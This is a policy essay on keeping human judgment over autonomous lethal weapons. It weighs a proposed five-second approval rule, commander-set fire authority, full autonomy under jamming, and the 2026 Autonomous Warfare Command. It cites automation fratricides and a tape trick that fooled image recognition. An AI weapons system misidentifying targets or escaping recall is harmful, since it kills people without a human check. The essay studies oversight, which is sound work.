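One argument for requiring a person to approve each lethal engagement is that the weapon does not fire if that person is inattentive. A person may also notice something that nobody thought to put in the settings. Ramos argues that this matters most in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He writes that people use behaviour and context to judge which it is, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He would welcome software that flagged contradictions in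 the evidence, but he wants a person to make the decision.

His own error shows that several sources can agree and still mislead an experienced officer, but not whether software would have done better. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. Those settings are less cluttered than a street, but not always clear enough to prevent misidentification. Patriot's victims in 2003 were in the air, and the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were at sea.

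Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in 2026 that Congress require by law that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and defensive weapons that must fire without delay would be exempt. The group's best argument is that the law would make those who want to remove the human decision justify doing so. A requirement for human control is harder to add once the services have bought weapons and built their tactics around them.

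The five-second minimum is weakly supported. It comes partly from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers take in a traffic scene, which suggested that people need at least three seconds and gain little after seven. Seeing where the cars are is much easier than working out whether a radar track is a friendly jet. The group also argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, which makes five a strange minimum. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, according to the British inquiry, which is already about 12 times the minimum. The exemption would also probably cover Patriot's use against missiles, which is the use that led to the accidents the group cites.

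A law of this kind would have to state what happens if the person does not answer within the five seconds. If the weapon then fires, the person has only a veto. The group acknowledges that time is not enough without training, a good display and a command culture that expects people to question the machine. The experiments on drone strikes support this, since participants with no time limit still deferred to worthless advice.

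### Limits set by commanders

The rival view is that the important human decision comes earlier. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) argues that the weapons control statuses (hold, tight and free) already let commanders match the authority to fire to the setting, without requiring a person to approve every shot. The column suggests that in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, few civilians would be present and a warship would be easy to recognise, so a commander could reasonably let the weapon engage by itself. In central Tehran, the same weapon should be on "hold", with a person authorising each engagement.

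This approach puts the decision with someone who has time to think, and it lets one person oversee more weapons because the commander does not have to answer every alert. The example of the 30 friendly drones shows how much a short authorisation can achieve.

The column's claim that target recognition in the strait is "nearly trivial" is optimistic. Neutral merchant ships may stay, friendly warships may lose their identification equipment, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make decoys look like warships. In Kuwait in 2003, next to a declared war, the aircraft most at risk from Patriot were friendly. A commander who relies on the control statuses still needs to know the software's error rates in that location.

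No public experiment compares crews working within tight limits set by a commander with crews who approve each shot. The accidents suggest that either arrangement fails if nobody checks the system's label for a target against independent evidence.

### Full delegation in some fights

Some threats arrive too quickly for anyone to approve a shot, and some weapons lose contact with the people who would approve it. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes full autonomy as a default but calls jamming the strongest operational case for allowing it. A drone that needs permission becomes useless when an enemy cuts its communications link, so requiring approval makes that link an obvious target.

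The best evidence for delegation under time pressure is Patriot's success against ballistic missiles in 2003, before batteries had to request permission for each shot. This evidence from missile defence applies poorly to a drone that searches for people or vehicles to attack.

The evidence on jamming is more mixed. Autonomy keeps a jammed drone working, but nobody can recall it if it goes wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's image recognition, trained on data from Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. Analysts could see that it was failing, which nobody could do with a drone that had lost its link. The group also cites researchers who caused software to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting tape on it. An enemy who found a similar trick could use it against every drone running the same software.

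Forces can reduce these risks without giving up the weapon. A drone that loses its link after an operator has chosen a particular tank could finish that attack, while one with no chosen target could return to base. The commander would authorise any wider autonomy in advance, for a named area and a few hours.

The Pentagon has not publicly settled on one of these positions. Its April targeting doctrine raised the prospect of completely autonomous systems. In June, according to NDTV, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised a network of AI agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

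### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reports that he wants operators and engineers to work together in rapid development cycles, buying decisions to move closer to frontline units, and systems to be tested in exercises and, when possible, in combat. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) explains the hurry by quoting Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, who says new drone technology can appear before an army has finished buying the last generation.

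Under Hegseth's memo, the new command would define joint needs and integrate forces "in support of geographic combatant commanders", according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Those regional commanders would presumably still control the use of force, so the new command would not necessarily decide when a weapon may fire by itself. The memo called for a plan for command relationships by 30 October.

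Vincent reports that officials intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, but the command's legal basis is disputed. Vincent says Congress must authorise it. The National Law Review explains that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though its budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

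In the Army's own guidance, issued on 1 October, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also told officials to prioritize fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and other equipment by fiscal 2028, and to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. The added specialists could ease the shortage of supervisors if the Army gives them time to supervise.

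Neither Military Times's accounts of the two memos nor Vincent's description of the November schedule mentions a provision on human supervision. The duties in Directive 3000.09 still apply, but the omission leaves open who will write the rules on modes and the number of weapons per operator.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the office leading the project power to set safety certification standards for most unmanned systems, oversee their operational tests, decide when they are ready for mass production and halt their fielding. The office has no authority over how forces use them in operations. The same memo tells the rest of the department that "Speed of execution is paramount". The office is therefore responsible both for rapid delivery and for deciding when to slow down, which is a good reason to have someone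 else check whether crews can catch a weapon's errors.

The Army's trials may show more clearly how supervision will work. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that one corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and another an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company. In South Korea, the Eighth Army will have attack helicopter pilots control the sensors of unmanned aircraft while flying their own helicopters, so their interaction time will compete with flying. In these trials, the Army could vary the number of systems per person, have several systems require a decision at once, and count how many planted errors each crew catches.
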